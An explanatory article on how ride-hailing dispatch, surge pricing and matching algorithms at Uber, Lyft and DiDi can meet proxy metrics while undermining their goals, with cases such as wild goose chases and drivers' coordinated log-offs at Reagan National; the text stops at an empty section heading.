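# How Marketplace Algorithms for Dispatch, Pricing and Matching Meet Their Metrics and Miss Their Goals

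## What marketplace algorithms optimize and how a metric can part from its goal

A two-sided marketplace brings together two groups that each need the other to take part, such as riders and drivers, diners and couriers, shoppers and sellers, or clients and freelancers. On the large platforms, software does work once done by taxi dispatchers and shop managers. It assigns drivers to passengers, sets the prices of trips and products, sets workers' pay and ranks search results. Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company DiDi together handled more than 28 billion trips in 2024, delivery orders included, according to Hall (2026) in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*.

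A marketplace algorithm works by raising or lowering a number, so its designers represent good service with something they can count, such as minutes until pickup or trips completed per hour. Service usually improves along with that number, but sometimes it gets worse as the number improves, and this can happen at several points in a single ride.

### One ride, from quote to rating

When a rider enters a destination, a ride-hailing app shows a price and an estimated time of arrival before the rider commits. Uber bases its price on the expected time and distance, demand patterns on that route at that time, and tolls, taxes and fees. When there are more requests than available drivers, the price may also include a temporary increase, known as surge pricing. In California, the quoted price is only an estimate for most rides, and the final price depends on the time and distance driven.

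At this step the quantity to predict is conversion, the probability that someone who sees the price accepts it and requests the ride. *On-Trip Matching and Pricing for Shared Rides* (2026) uses a simple model in which every rider has a maximum price he or she would pay. If F(p) is the share of riders whose maximum is below the price p, then conversion is 1 − F(p), and the average revenue from each person who sees the quote is p × (1 − F(p)). Conversion is highest when the ride is free, but revenue is highest at some price above zero. Both also depend on riders who decline the price, and those riders leave little data. *Pricing rides as option contracts* (2026) plots a week of real prices on one route and marks the ones that led to paid rides. Only some did, so a study of completed rides alone would miss the prices at which riders closed the app.

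After a rider requests a trip, the platform decides which driver to send and when, which is called dispatch. Dispatch is one kind of matching, which includes any rule for pairing or ranking the two sides of a marketplace, such as the ranking of search results. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how Lyft does dispatch. Every few seconds, Lyft's software assigns a weight to each possible pair of a waiting rider and a free driver. It then picks the set of pairs with the largest total weight, giving each rider at most one driver and each driver at most one rider.

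Their example shows why a short pause before dispatch can help. Driver B is two minutes from Rider 1, and Driver A is three. A moment later Rider 2 appears, five minutes from B and ten from A. If B has already gone to Rider 1, A must fetch Rider 2, and the pickups take 2 + 10 = 12 minutes in total. Waiting for both requests allows the opposite assignment, which takes 3 + 5 = 8 minutes.

The matches then depend on the weights, which Lyft can choose to reflect its goals. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues, 2026) lists predicted pickup time, trip length, pay and driver utilization among the ingredients. (Utilization is the share of drivers' logged-in time or mileage spent carrying passengers.) Improving one measure often worsens another. If Lyft waits longer before matching a batch, drivers have shorter trips to the pickup points, but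 riders wait longer to be assigned a driver.

A common industry pipeline works in stages. It first predicts how likely a driver is to answer a request and how likely the driver or passenger is to cancel afterwards. A hand-written formula then combines these predictions into weights, which the software uses to assign drivers. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenMatch*, point out that better predictions at one stage need not produce better assignments at the end. They replaced the stages with a single trained model, which DiDi tested in five cities in its international markets. The model's training targets come from completed trips, so it still relies on a countable outcome as a proxy for a good ride.

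The driver still has to accept the ride. Traditionally, the platform offers it to one driver at a time, who has perhaps ten or twenty seconds to answer, and a refusal sends the rider back to wait for a later round. Ekbatani and colleagues used Lyft's data to simulate offering a ride to several drivers at once. Giving the ride to the first driver who accepts is fastest, but waiting for all of them to answer and then choosing the best-placed one gives better matches. Lyft can favor either speed or match quality, and has to decide which of them it is measuring.

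In Britain, Uber once took a fixed share of the passenger's fare, first 20 percent and later 25 percent, and the driver received the rest. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports that in London the passenger's price and the driver's fee began to vary independently in early 2023. Both now depend on place, time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. In *More transparency with Upfront Fares* (2025), Uber tells American drivers that they will see the fare and the drop-off location before they accept a trip, and that demand at the destination can affect the fare. Under this scheme, Uber no longer posts set rates for time and distance. It names several inputs to the driver's fare, but no quantity that the fare is supposed to maximize.

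Riders can rate a trip up to five stars after the drop-off, and Lyft treats the share of completed rides with five stars as one of its measures of success. Drawing on an argument by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, Hall notes that pay per trip rewards speed and volume, which are easy to count, and that ratings give drivers a reason to care about safety and courtesy as well. But Lyft's measure leaves out a rider who gave up after waiting 15 minutes, because it counts only completed rides.

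### Goal and proxy

The goal is what the designer or rule-maker wants to happen, and the proxy is the measurable quantity that takes its place. Uber's principles for pricing and matching include "expanding access" and "delivering reliability". In Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, engineers describe the goal as short waits for riders and high earnings for drivers. Their system uses reinforcement learning, which trains software by attaching a numerical reward to the results of its choices. The rewards here are utilization and throughput. These are sensible proxies, because a driver with a passenger is earning and a completed trip gets a rider to their destination. But a driver can carry passengers all day at poor rates, and a city in which every car is full has none available for the next request.

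An invented town makes the gap easier to see. Its only ride-hailing platform receives 100 requests an hour. Eighty come from the centre, where a car arrives in 4 minutes, and 20 from the outskirts, where it takes 14. The platform wants everyone who needs a ride to get one soon. It measures the average wait on completed trips:

(80 × 4 + 20 × 14) / 100 = 6 minutes.

Now suppose the outskirts get no service. The average wait falls by a third, to 4 minutes, but people in the centre wait as long as before and 20 people an hour have no ride. Objective exploitation is behaviour that satisfies a proxy while undermining the goal the proxy stands for, whether it comes from software, users or the company itself.

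The problem is commonly summarized by Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997. The idea goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management*, a paper on British monetary policy from a 1975 conference in Sydney (reprinted in 1984). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, describes how central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply in the early 1970s. Each tended to choose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the measures chosen as targets had fared worst.

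The same account calls the law a humorous, throwaway line that rested on limited observation. The law is best read as a warning about a tendency. It does not specify a mechanism, and at least three different ones occur on marketplaces.

### Three routes from one to the other

Drivers in the invented town might bring about the 4-minute average on purpose. If the platform pays a bonus to every driver whose average pickup time stays under five minutes, drivers could earn it by declining requests from the outskirts, without breaking any rule. This is gaming, which is objective exploitation that people or firms commit knowingly under a rule that applies to them. Companies can also game rules written by regulators.

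The same result can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the software forecasts next week's demand from this week's completed trips. After one week with few completed trips on the outskirts, the forecast drops, fewer cars wait nearby, and riders complete even fewer trips the following week. In the platform's records, hardly anyone in the area now appears to want a ride. This is a feedback loop, in which an algorithm's output changes the data or conditions that determine its next output.

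Such loops are normal in marketplace algorithms. Uber's matching system uses past trips to estimate how valuable it is for a driver to be in a given place at a given time, and it nudges drivers towards the more valuable places. This changes the pattern of trips, and the new trips become training data for the model, which Uber retrains weekly and has deployed in over 400 cities. A model trained only on completed trips has no information about idle drivers, so Uber's engineers added idle periods to the data with a reward of zero. The matching software also relies less on the model when its predictions get worse. In Uber's own experiments, driver earnings rose by 0.52 percent and rider cancellations fell by 2.2 percent, so a loop does not have to make results worse. The outcome depends on whether a mistake in one round shows up in the data for the next.

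The remaining route is proxy drift, the gradual loss of the link between a proxy and its goal while the proxy is in use. It can happen even if the figure doesn't change. In the town's first year, riders order from the kerb, and minutes of waiting are a fair guide to how annoyed they are. A few years later, most of them order from home, ten minutes ahead, and are annoyed by drivers who cancel. The average wait is still 6 minutes, but it no longer has much to do with whether riders are happy with the service.

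Real cases often combine these routes, but it is worth trying to separate them because they need different repairs. A better bonus rule may stop drivers from turning down outskirts trips, but it won't fix a forecast trained on data that its own errors have distorted. That forecast needs data on the trips that never took place. Neither repair helps when the measure itself has drifted from the goal, and the platform may then have to replace it.

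### Questions and evidence

Six questions apply to every case: what the designer or regulator wanted, what they measured instead, who could affect the measure, what happened, how anyone knows, and what the repair did.

A metric can leave out part of its goal even when nothing seems to have gone wrong. In 2021 Lyft began weighting possible matches by estimates of how much each trip would add to a driver's earnings over the following hours. It wanted to improve service for riders and increase drivers' income. The share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13 percent, the share that riders cancelled fell by 3 percent, and the share of completed rides with five stars rose by 1 percent. All three figures leave out people who saw a quote but never requested a ride. In principle, a price rise that deterred riders could therefore have reduced the share of requests without a driver. However,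 Lyft also estimates that its drivers served millions of additional riders a year, which is evidence against that explanation.

Azagirre and colleagues report that Lyft tested the new software by switching it on and off in blocks of hours, for weeks, in most of its markets. This is a serious test, but company tests can mislead, as one of the eight cases shows. The estimate of more than $30 million a year in extra revenue comes from Lyft's internal models, which outsiders cannot rerun.

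Each of the eight cases meets three conditions. A platform or regulator had put the system into real use. The rule was public, or researchers had worked it out. The evidence went beyond anecdote: an experiment, a large body of records, an official finding or the company's own account. That evidence shows actual harm in some cases and, in others, only that someone could satisfy the proxy while undermining the goal.

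Platforms publish little about their failures and hold most of the data, which biases the selection of cases. Even their rules are only partly public. Uber states on its public page that it "may test functionality and pricing in ways not described" there. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FairFare*, found that organizers who speak for drivers usually have to argue from stories and screenshots. Platforms dismiss these as cherry-picked while withholding the complete records. Calacci and colleagues built a tool for pooling drivers' records and gathered data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers in 18 months.

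Binns and colleagues instead used data protection law to obtain Uber's files on 258 British drivers and 1.5 million trips. They found that Uber's median cut rose in the year after the London pricing change, that its cut reached 50 percent on some trips, and that drivers spent more time waiting for work. Uber had earlier responded to press reports of a 47 percent cut by saying that such rates do not hold when averaged over a week. Both projects depended on volunteers, who may differ from other drivers. Many academic studies rely on data that a platform agreed to share, which Hall warns limits scientific independence and makes results hard to reproduce.

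The eight cases therefore over-represent failures where a regulator demanded records, workers collected them, or a company announced a fix. They leave out failures that a company quietly fixed or that nobody noticed, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

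## Sending the nearest free driver at once: how ride-hailing dispatch can collapse

The simplest way to dispatch drivers is to send the nearest free one the moment a request arrives. Economists call this rule first dispatch, and by 2017 many ride-hailing services had committed to it. It serves the requesting rider well, because no other free driver could arrive sooner and the app can immediately show a car on its way. Short pickups also help drivers by leaving them more time to carry passengers.

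The platform's goal is to carry as many people as possible without long waits. First dispatch uses a narrower proxy, the pickup time of the current request, and doesn't account for the next rider, who may need the same driver. This hardly matters when plenty of cars are free. When cars are scarce, the nearest free driver may be 15 minutes away, and the rule still sends that driver.

Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explained how such long drives, which they call wild goose chases, can harm a whole market. The economist Richard Arnott had anticipated the failure in 1996 but thought it a theoretical curiosity. The final version of the paper, *Matching and Pricing in Ride Hailing* (Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl, 2025), was published in *Management Science*. Its main finding is that high demand can set off a cycle of few idle drivers, long pickups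 and low earnings, which drastically reduces welfare (the total benefit to riders, drivers and the platform, less the cost of drivers' time). Uber supplied the data for the 2017 draft and employed Knoepfle when each version came out.

### Why longer pickups can mean fewer trips

The argument starts from a count of drivers in a city where conditions are steady. Let L be the number of drivers logged in, Q the number of trips per minute, t the average length of a trip in minutes and T the average pickup time. Every driver is idle, en route to a rider or carrying one. Call the number of idle drivers I. If Q trips begin each minute and each lasts t minutes, then tQ drivers are carrying someone at any moment. By the same reasoning, TQ drivers are en route. So

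L = I + tQ + TQ.

Pickup time depends on how many drivers are idle, since the nearest one is likely to be closer when there are more of them. I(T) is the number of idle drivers the city needs for an average pickup time of T. Solving for Q gives the supply of trips, S:

S = (L − I(T)) / (t + T).

The top of the fraction is the number of busy drivers, and the bottom is how long each trip keeps a driver busy. Longer pickups raise both, because fewer drivers need to be idle and each trip takes more of a driver's time. While pickups are short, the first effect is larger and supply rises. Once hardly any drivers are idle, there are no more to put to work, so longer pickups only make each trip slower and the supply curve bends back. A taxi hailed in the street has no drive to the pickup, so the bottom of its fraction is just t and its supply curve does not bend.

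An illustrative town has 100 drivers and 15-minute trips, and a pickup time of T minutes requires I(T) = 400/T² idle cars. T is squared because halving the pickup time takes four times as many idle cars if cars are spread evenly over a flat area and travel in straight lines at a constant speed.

| Pickup time | Idle drivers | En route | Carrying a rider | Trips per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 44.4 | 9.3 | 46.3 | 3.1 |
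| 6 minutes | 11.1 | 25.4 | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| 17 minutes | 1.4 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 3.1 |

The town completes about as many trips with 17-minute pickups as with 3-minute ones. In the slow case, more than half the drivers are on their way to distant passengers. The utilization rate, counted as time with a passenger, is 46 percent in both cases, so a manager can't use it to detect the long pickups. Counting every driver with an assignment as productive would be even more misleading, because the rate would then be 99 percent in the slow case and 56 percent in the fast one.

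### How a shortage feeds itself

Suppose a concert ends and requests rise above 4.2 a minute, about the most the town can serve. Under first dispatch, every idle driver gets a job, even if it is across town. Pickups take longer, so drivers complete fewer trips. The longer waits put some riders off until the remaining requests match what the drivers can handle, perhaps at 17-minute pickups and 3.1 trips a minute.

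Drivers' pay falls as well. If p is the price of a trip and τ the share the platform keeps, each driver earns (1 − τ)pQ/L per minute. At $10 a trip after the platform's cut, drivers in the town make about $25 an hour when pickups take 6 minutes and about $18 when they take 17. Some log off. If 20 of the 100 leave, the most the town can serve drops by more than a fifth, from 4.2 trips a minute to 3.3, because the remaining drivers are also further apart. Pickups then get longer again, and pay falls further.

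This feedback loop can start without anyone cheating, and every rider still gets the nearest free driver. In an ordinary market a lower price brings more sales, but in a wild goose chase it brings more requests, longer pickups and fewer completed trips. Castillo and colleagues prove that in their model a large enough price rise always ends the chase.

### What Uber's Manhattan records show

The 2017 draft tests this on Uber trips in Manhattan from December 2016 to February 2017. For each half-hour, the data give the total time drivers spent idle, en route to pickups and carrying riders. They also show how many people opened the app, how many requested a trip and what happened to each request.

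Castillo and colleagues define slack as the number of idle drivers divided by the number en route. In their model, a chase begins when slack falls below a threshold that depends on how much one more idle driver shortens pickups. In the illustrative town, the threshold is exactly a half, and slack is 4.8 with 3-minute pickups and 0.03 with 17-minute ones. Castillo and colleagues put the threshold for Manhattan between a quarter and a half. Slack was below a half in 11.4 percent of the half-hours and below a quarter in 1.36 percent.

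Service got worse around that point. When slack was above five, between 10 and 15 percent of requests did not end in a completed trip. That share climbed steeply as slack approached a half, mostly because riders cancelled. Estimated arrival times jumped, more people opened the app and found no car nearby, and a smaller share of those who opened it requested a ride. Very few requests failed because no driver was available, partly because the app warned people when no car was near. An operator who watched only the share of requests matched with a driver could have missed most of this decline.

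They also looked for the bend itself. They sorted the half-hours into five groups by the number of drivers working, then compared completed trips with the arrival time shown to riders just after matching. They used this estimate because actual pickup times would have left out riders who cancelled over a long wait. In the three groups with the fewest drivers, trips clearly declined once the estimate passed about five minutes. In the other two groups, the curve flattened but did not clearly turn down.

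Some of this pattern is mechanical, as the draft acknowledges, because pickups are bound to be long when few drivers are idle. The better evidence is that service worsened suddenly near a threshold calculated from the theory. But Uber was already using surge pricing, so the market in the records sometimes slipped past the threshold and recovered, and the full collapse appears only in the model. Surge prices rose sharply only when slack fell below about 0.3, after service had started to suffer, and the draft suggests that Uber might gain by raising them sooner.

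### Raising the price or refusing the ride

All the repairs try to keep some drivers idle. Surge pricing does this by discouraging requests when cars are scarce. A platform would want it because pricing too low does much more harm than pricing too high. In the model fitted to Manhattan, a price 30 percent below the best one reduces welfare by 41 percent, while a price 30 percent above it reduces welfare by less than 4 percent.

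A platform restricted to one price would therefore have to set it for its worst hours. Castillo and colleagues used a model to calculate the welfare-maximizing price for each hour of the week between 7 am and 10 pm, and then the best single price for all of them. The single price was at the 92nd percentile of the hourly prices, above the best hourly price in all but seven hours. In this account, surge pricing mostly lowers prices in quiet hours. According to Uber's page for the conference version, Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2018), a ban on surge pricing would probably lead to "always-high prices". This assumes that a platform would respond to a ban by changing its prices and not its dispatch rule.

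A platform could also ration rides. Refusing requests at random would end a chase, but it would turn away someone rushing to a hospital as readily as someone who could easily walk. A maximum dispatch radius instead refuses the riders whose pickups would tie up a driver for longest. This gives it one advantage over a higher price, which takes no account of pickup distance. Uber had a limit of around twenty minutes in 2017, but used it only to prevent extreme cases and did not tighten it when cars were scarce.

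With a smaller radius, the platform could queue distant riders until a driver came free nearby. The 2017 draft concedes that this might look attractive from a social point of view. Its objections are largely commercial: riders might switch to a competitor, and interviews inside Uber suggested that product leaders would hate to stop showing riders a car as soon as they request one. Instant matching had become a selling point, even though it caused the problem. The 2025 version finds that some changes to matching can prevent wild goose chases, but surge pricing performs better. Given Knoepfle's job and the source of the data, this comparison deserves more outside scrutiny than the formula for trip supply, which anyone can check.

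Matching requests in batches, as Lyft does, shortens the average pickup, and it works best when there are several drivers to choose from. In the slow version of the illustrative town, only one or two drivers are idle at a time and a request arrives every twenty seconds, so a two-second batch rarely offers a choice of matches. Longer batches would offer more choice, but they would in effect put riders in a queue. Batching can make a wild goose chase less likely, but it doesn't limit the demand that causes one.

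Raising fares can leave riders worse off even when it shortens their waits. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, studied increases in Uber's fares and found that drivers' hourly earnings returned to about their old level in roughly two months. Riders waited less but probably lost overall. One would expect this in a market that is working normally most of the time, because a permanent increase then adds little protection against collapse. Surge pricing limits the increase to the hours when it is needed, although it also gives drivers reasons to send the system false signals or decline short trips.

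### Who gains from surge pricing

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits From Surge Pricing?*, used a model built on Uber data to estimate the effects of surge pricing compared with uniform pricing, under which Uber still chooses the overall price level but cannot vary it with conditions. Surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15 percent of gross revenue. Riders gain 3.57 percent and drivers lose 0.98 percent, while Uber's current profits fall by 0.50 percent. Riders at every income level benefit. Drivers who work long hours, especially women, lose the most.

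These figures depend heavily on the model, and they changed considerably before publication. In Castillo's January 2020 draft, which used data from Houston, the total gain was 3.53 percent and the riders' gain was 6.97 percent. In the October 2020 draft, they were 1.59 and 5.25 percent. Riders gain in both drafts and in the published version.

Evidence from another company also points to a split among drivers. In *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*, Christopher Tang, a professor of supply-chain management, describes a study of a Chinese platform. Under surge pricing, full-time drivers worked 2 percent fewer hours and earned 7.8 percent less a week, while part-timers worked 17 percent more hours and earned 21.3 percent more. A platform needs extra drivers at busy times to prevent a chase, but they also take trips from full-timers. A platform that tracks only the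 number of drivers on the road would count the extra part-timers as a success and overlook the full-timers' lost income.

### Putting a value on where a driver ends up

First dispatch also doesn't account for where a trip leaves the driver, and neither does batching if its only aim is short pickups. A driver who finishes a trip in an empty suburb is farther from the next request than one who finishes downtown at rush hour.

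DiDi and Lyft deal with this by using reinforcement learning to estimate V(s), the amount a driver in situation s (mainly a place and time) can expect to earn over the coming hours. Azagirre and colleagues give the example of two Lyft drivers who log on in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before stopping and the other earns $150, so the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225.

The software then scores a possible trip by its fare plus the change in the driver's prospects. Leaving out cancellations and the discount on later earnings, the score is

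r + V(s′) − V(s),

where r is the fare and s′ is the driver's situation after the drop-off. Take an invented driver in a place worth $200. A $15 trip to a place worth $195 scores 15 + 195 − 200 = 10. A $20 trip to a place worth $170 scores −10, despite the higher fare. These scores become the weights for batched matching.

After each assignment, the software compares its old estimate with the fare plus the value of the destination, and moves the estimate part of the way towards the result:

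V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + V(s′) − V(s)).

The learning rate α sets the size of each update to a value. Idle drivers bring in a reward of zero, so values decline where drivers sit waiting. Lyft updates its values continuously. Around New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the values rose well above those of the week before.

*RideGym* (2026) reports that many later systems inherited this design of learning a value and then matching. Liu and colleagues report in *GenMatch* that DiDi's deployed dispatcher still assigns weights to driver-rider pairs and uses them to find the best overall assignment.

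DiDi also uses the fare as the reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022). It averages the fare over recent trips from the same area so that promotions and temporary prices do not distort the values. The weight for each pair combines the fare and the change in the driver's prospects, minus a penalty for factors such as a long pickup. The software then multiplies the result by the probability that the trip will be completed. DiDi decided how much each part should count by searching in a simulator for the settings that maximized an objective such as total driver income. In one city the search set the penalty for distant pickups close to zero. In another, where riders cancelled more, it was about a hundred times larger. Riders' waiting time counted mainly insofar as it reduced drivers' income.

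DiDi tested a limited version in five cities for two weeks, switching every three hours between the new software and its standard short-sighted method. Average driver income rose by 1.34 percent, and the share of requests that ended in a completed trip rose by 0.42 percent. The gains came from the larger cities. In the two smallest, the completion rate fell by 0.8 and 1.1 percent, though driver income rose slightly in one of them. Chance might explain changes this small, but they fit the concern that a reward based on fares could raise driver income slightly while fewer riders complete their trips.

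After fully launching the software in one large city, DiDi compared that city with others before and after the change and estimated a 5.35 percent improvement in a major performance metric. This comparison is weaker evidence than a test that switches the software on and off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the reliably measured gains at DiDi at around one percent and notes that the method the software replaced was already strong.

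Lyft's test used blocks of more than four hours and discarded the data around each change, because most of its measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. They settled slowly because the software can move drivers across a city only by giving them trips that happen to go the right way. If DiDi's cities adjusted as slowly, most of the data from its three-hour blocks came from the transition.

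The reward adds up dollars without regard to which drivers receive them, and it counts a higher fare as an improvement even though the rider pays it. It does not guarantee service to places that drivers would rather avoid. Taken literally, Lyft's published formula leaves the rider with the −10 trip unmatched, because adding that pair would lower the total. Lyft's working system has many features that the formula omits, and its riders got better service on average, though an average can improve while service gets worse in some neighbourhoods. An early version ignored some complications of the real marketplace and recommended poor matches in what Azagirre and colleagues call "a nontrivial number of cases".

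### Waiting on purpose

DiDi has recently moved further from first dispatch by delaying some matches. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes software that sorts each possible pair of driver and rider into a tier and holds back the less promising pairs in case a better match appears. It works like a dispatch radius without a fixed cut-off, since distant pairs tend to wait longer.

This system receives a reward of +1 for each completed trip and a penalty for each cancellation, which is larger when the passenger cancels than when the driver does. Further terms discourage needless delay. In a 21-day test in five Brazilian cities, the system raised trip completion by 0.49 percent and driver income by 0.50 percent compared with DiDi's earlier hold rules. Holding back bad offers also cut the time from request to acceptance by 1.8 percent.

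The results depended on how the matches were delayed. When DiDi delayed only the worst tier, by a fixed 30 seconds, completion fell by 2.74 percent and driver income by 3.30 percent. Removing the extra terms from the reward turned the gains into losses of nearly 2 percent. The version that worked had an explicit limit on how often the software could delay a match that would have ended in a completed trip.

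A few months later, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argued in *ALIGN-HOLD* that hand-written rewards of this kind are hard to get right because what riders and drivers want varies by place and time. They instead trained a model to produce the reward. It learns from pairs of related events, such as two attempts to find a driver for the same request, and gives the preferred event a higher score. In a 28-day test against the earlier system, completion rose by a further 0.57 percent and driver income by 0.64 percent, while passengers' cancellations after a driver had accepted fell by 2.07 percent. DiDi now uses the system across Brazil.

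Zhang and colleagues count one attempt as preferred to another if it ended in a completed trip and the other did not. Nobody asked the riders or drivers which they preferred. The model can learn which circumstances make completion likely, but two completed trips never form a training pair, even if one rider waited two minutes and the other twenty.

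## Drivers who feed the system false signals to raise their pay

Surge pricing depends on knowing how scarce drivers are. The platform compares the riders who want a car in an area with the free drivers logged in there. Uber does not publish the full formula, but Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, use a simple version that captures the idea. Let D be the number of riders who want a trip and S the number of drivers offering one. If S is at least as large as D, riders pay the base fare. If S is smaller, the fare is

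p = p_base + p_max × (D − S) / D,

where p_max is the surcharge when no driver is available. Suppose an area has ten riders, ten free drivers and a maximum surcharge of $15. Nobody pays extra. If four drivers log off, the surcharge becomes 15 × 4/10 = $6. The formula gives the same $6 whether those four drivers went home or are still sitting in their cars, waiting for the price to rise.

The designers want to relieve real shortages of drivers. They measure a shortage by the gap between requests and logged-in drivers, and drivers can widen that gap by logging out.

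### The parking lot at Reagan National

In May 2019, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, a report by the Washington-area television station WJLA, described drivers at the airport switching off their apps together several times a night to raise fares. Between 120 and 150 drivers would fill the Uber and Lyft lot, sometimes for hours, to wait for the evening rush. They all went offline for a minute or two, then came back when the fare was high enough. Passengers paid extra because cars seemed scarce, although the drivers were still in the lot. In an interview quoted by Youn (2019) in *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, one driver said that they knew the landing times and went offline five minutes before a plane came in, and that the surcharge reached $10, $12 and sometimes $19. Gizmodo's *Are Uber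 and Lyft Drivers Gaming Surge Pricing* adds that one driver watched the price on a different app and told the others when to return.

The drivers said they did it because their pay no longer covered their expenses. They complained that Uber was taking 35 to 40 percent of fares and that nobody held the company to account. On May 8, about a week before the report, drivers in many cities had logged off in protest over pay.

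Lyft replied that such behaviour broke its guidelines, that drivers could lose their accounts for it, and that most of its drivers earned $20 an hour on average. Uber called the practice "neither widespread or permissible" and said it had technical safeguards against it. Drive United, an ad hoc drivers' union, did not deny the log-offs but described them as drivers working together within the companies' terms. Salon's *Uber is upset that its underpaid drivers are gaming the app* (2019) reports that in June, after drivers elsewhere had told WJLA similar stories, Uber said it could be difficult to tell a natural price spike from a manipulated one. WJLA had found no evidence of the practice at Washington's other two large airports, Dulles and Baltimore-Washington.

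### What a driver gains by staying off

A driver who stays offline risks losing a passenger to one who stays online. Schröder and colleagues model this choice as a game with two drivers and an average of D customers, where D is between one and two. If both drivers stay online, they share the customers at the ordinary fare. If only one goes offline, the other is sure of a customer at a somewhat higher fare, and the offline driver gets any remaining demand. If both go offline, the fare rises to its maximum, and both then return and accept customers before the software can lower it.

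With a base fare of $20 and a maximum surcharge of $12, each driver can expect to earn the following:

| Average customers (D) | Both stay on | You stay on, the other goes off | You go off, the other stays on | Both go off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $22.00 | $4.40 | $19.20 |
| 1.6 | $16.00 | $24.50 | $14.70 | $25.60 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $25.33 | $20.27 | $28.80 |

When there are 1.2 customers on average, staying online pays better whatever the other driver does. So both stay online and earn $12 each, although they could have earned $19.20 each by going offline together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With 1.6 customers, each driver does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other, which game theorists call a stag hunt. With 1.8 customers, going offline always pays better, because even the driver who comes back last will probably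 find a passenger.

The table assumes that riders accept any fare. If some of them give up as the price rises, going offline becomes riskier for drivers and raises their pay in fewer situations.

Drivers who plan to go offline together can trust one another more easily in an airport lot, because they can see each other and anyone who goes back online early may be parked beside the same people the next night. They can tell from flight times when demand is about to jump, and one person can signal when to go back online. Most of the nearby supply is already in the lot, whereas in a city centre a driver who knows nothing of the plan can pick up a passenger from the next street.

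Even a successful log-off may not make drivers better off as a group. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) models an area where drivers and riders keep arriving and the platform changes its prices gradually. Drivers go offline when the price falls below one level and return when it rises past another. Under some conditions this is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no driver can gain by deviating alone, and the cycle repeats. But if the market is dense enough, drivers earn less in total under every such cycle than they would at a steady price. Some get a high fare, but the price drops after everyone returns, and many others are paid less than the steady price. Drivers also spend more time waiting. Riders who get a car may pay less on average, but while drivers are offline, a rider may be unable to get a car at any price.

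The two models differ in how many drivers get the high fare. In the two-driver game, both get it because they act before the software reacts. With more than a hundred drivers, the number depends on how fast the price falls when they return. The driver who spoke to WJLA said everyone got the surge, but nobody has published earnings records from the lot that would settle the question.

### From forum posts to price records

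Researchers had heard about coordinated log-offs before the Reagan story. In *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) studied how Uber drivers respond to management by software. They grouped the responses into guessing how the system works, resisting it, switching to other platforms and gaming it. The team interviewed drivers in New York and London and analysed 1,012 posts from the forum UberPeople.net, according to *Uber drivers are gaming the system*, a University of Warwick press release on the research from August 2017. In one exchange a driver wrote, "Guys stay logged off until surge." When another warned that Uber would find out, the first replied that Uber already knew, because it happened every week.

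Posts like these are evidence that drivers discussed the tactic and that at least one thought it was routine, but they don't establish how many people logged off or whether the price moved. Sekani Wright, a Los Angeles driver, raised both doubts at the time in the column *Your Private Driver*. Wright had never seen more than a few dozen drivers commit to a log-off, in a city with thousands available at any time. Even if more joined, Wright argued, other drivers would take the waiting passengers, and the mass return would wipe out the surge. Wright also pointed out that the release got the drivers' share of fares wrong. The point about numbers doesn't hold for the Reagan lot two years later, because a hundred drivers are a large share of the supply at one airport. The point about the mass return resembles the result Yu and colleagues later proved for dense markets.

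Schröder and colleagues looked for signs of the log-offs in Uber's prices. Between May 31 and June 25, 2019, they collected about 28 million price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents, checking each route every 2 to 30 seconds for several days. Sixty-three of the routes began at airports and the rest at railway stations, convention centres and other city locations.

They used Reagan National as their reference case. They isolated the surge fee by subtracting the ordinary charges for time and distance, then compared it with the number of seats on arriving planes, a rough measure of demand. Between 8 pm and 2 am, the surge fee rose and fell repeatedly with no apparent relation to arrivals, even after allowing for delays between landing and requesting a ride. Traffic was light and the base cost was steady, so longer trips did not explain the spikes.

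To compare cities, they measured how much each fare changed from minute to minute relative to its base cost. A statistical model separated small, slow changes, typical of traffic, from large, fast ones, typical of surge. Routes with many large, fast changes resembled Reagan's. Six routes stood out, two in New York and one each in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and Chennai.

Price records can identify places worth investigating, but they cannot prove what drivers intended. The researchers had no data on how many drivers were logged in at any moment. The number of plane seats only approximates demand, because the share of passengers who want an Uber can change through the evening. Reagan counts as a confirmed case because drivers there described what they were doing, but the Warsaw data include no such accounts. Repeated spikes can also have an innocent cause. Yu and colleagues cite research by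 Freund and van Ryzin in which a system with only a high and a low price produces cycles in the number of drivers even when no one is gaming it. Schröder and colleagues say their results do not imply that drivers caused all the spikes at these places.

Uber's own logs would be much stronger evidence. If they showed dozens of phones in one lot going offline within seconds of each other and coming back together, night after night, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence. Zalmanson told ABC News that only Uber could detect these patterns with near certainty.

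### Trips that never took place

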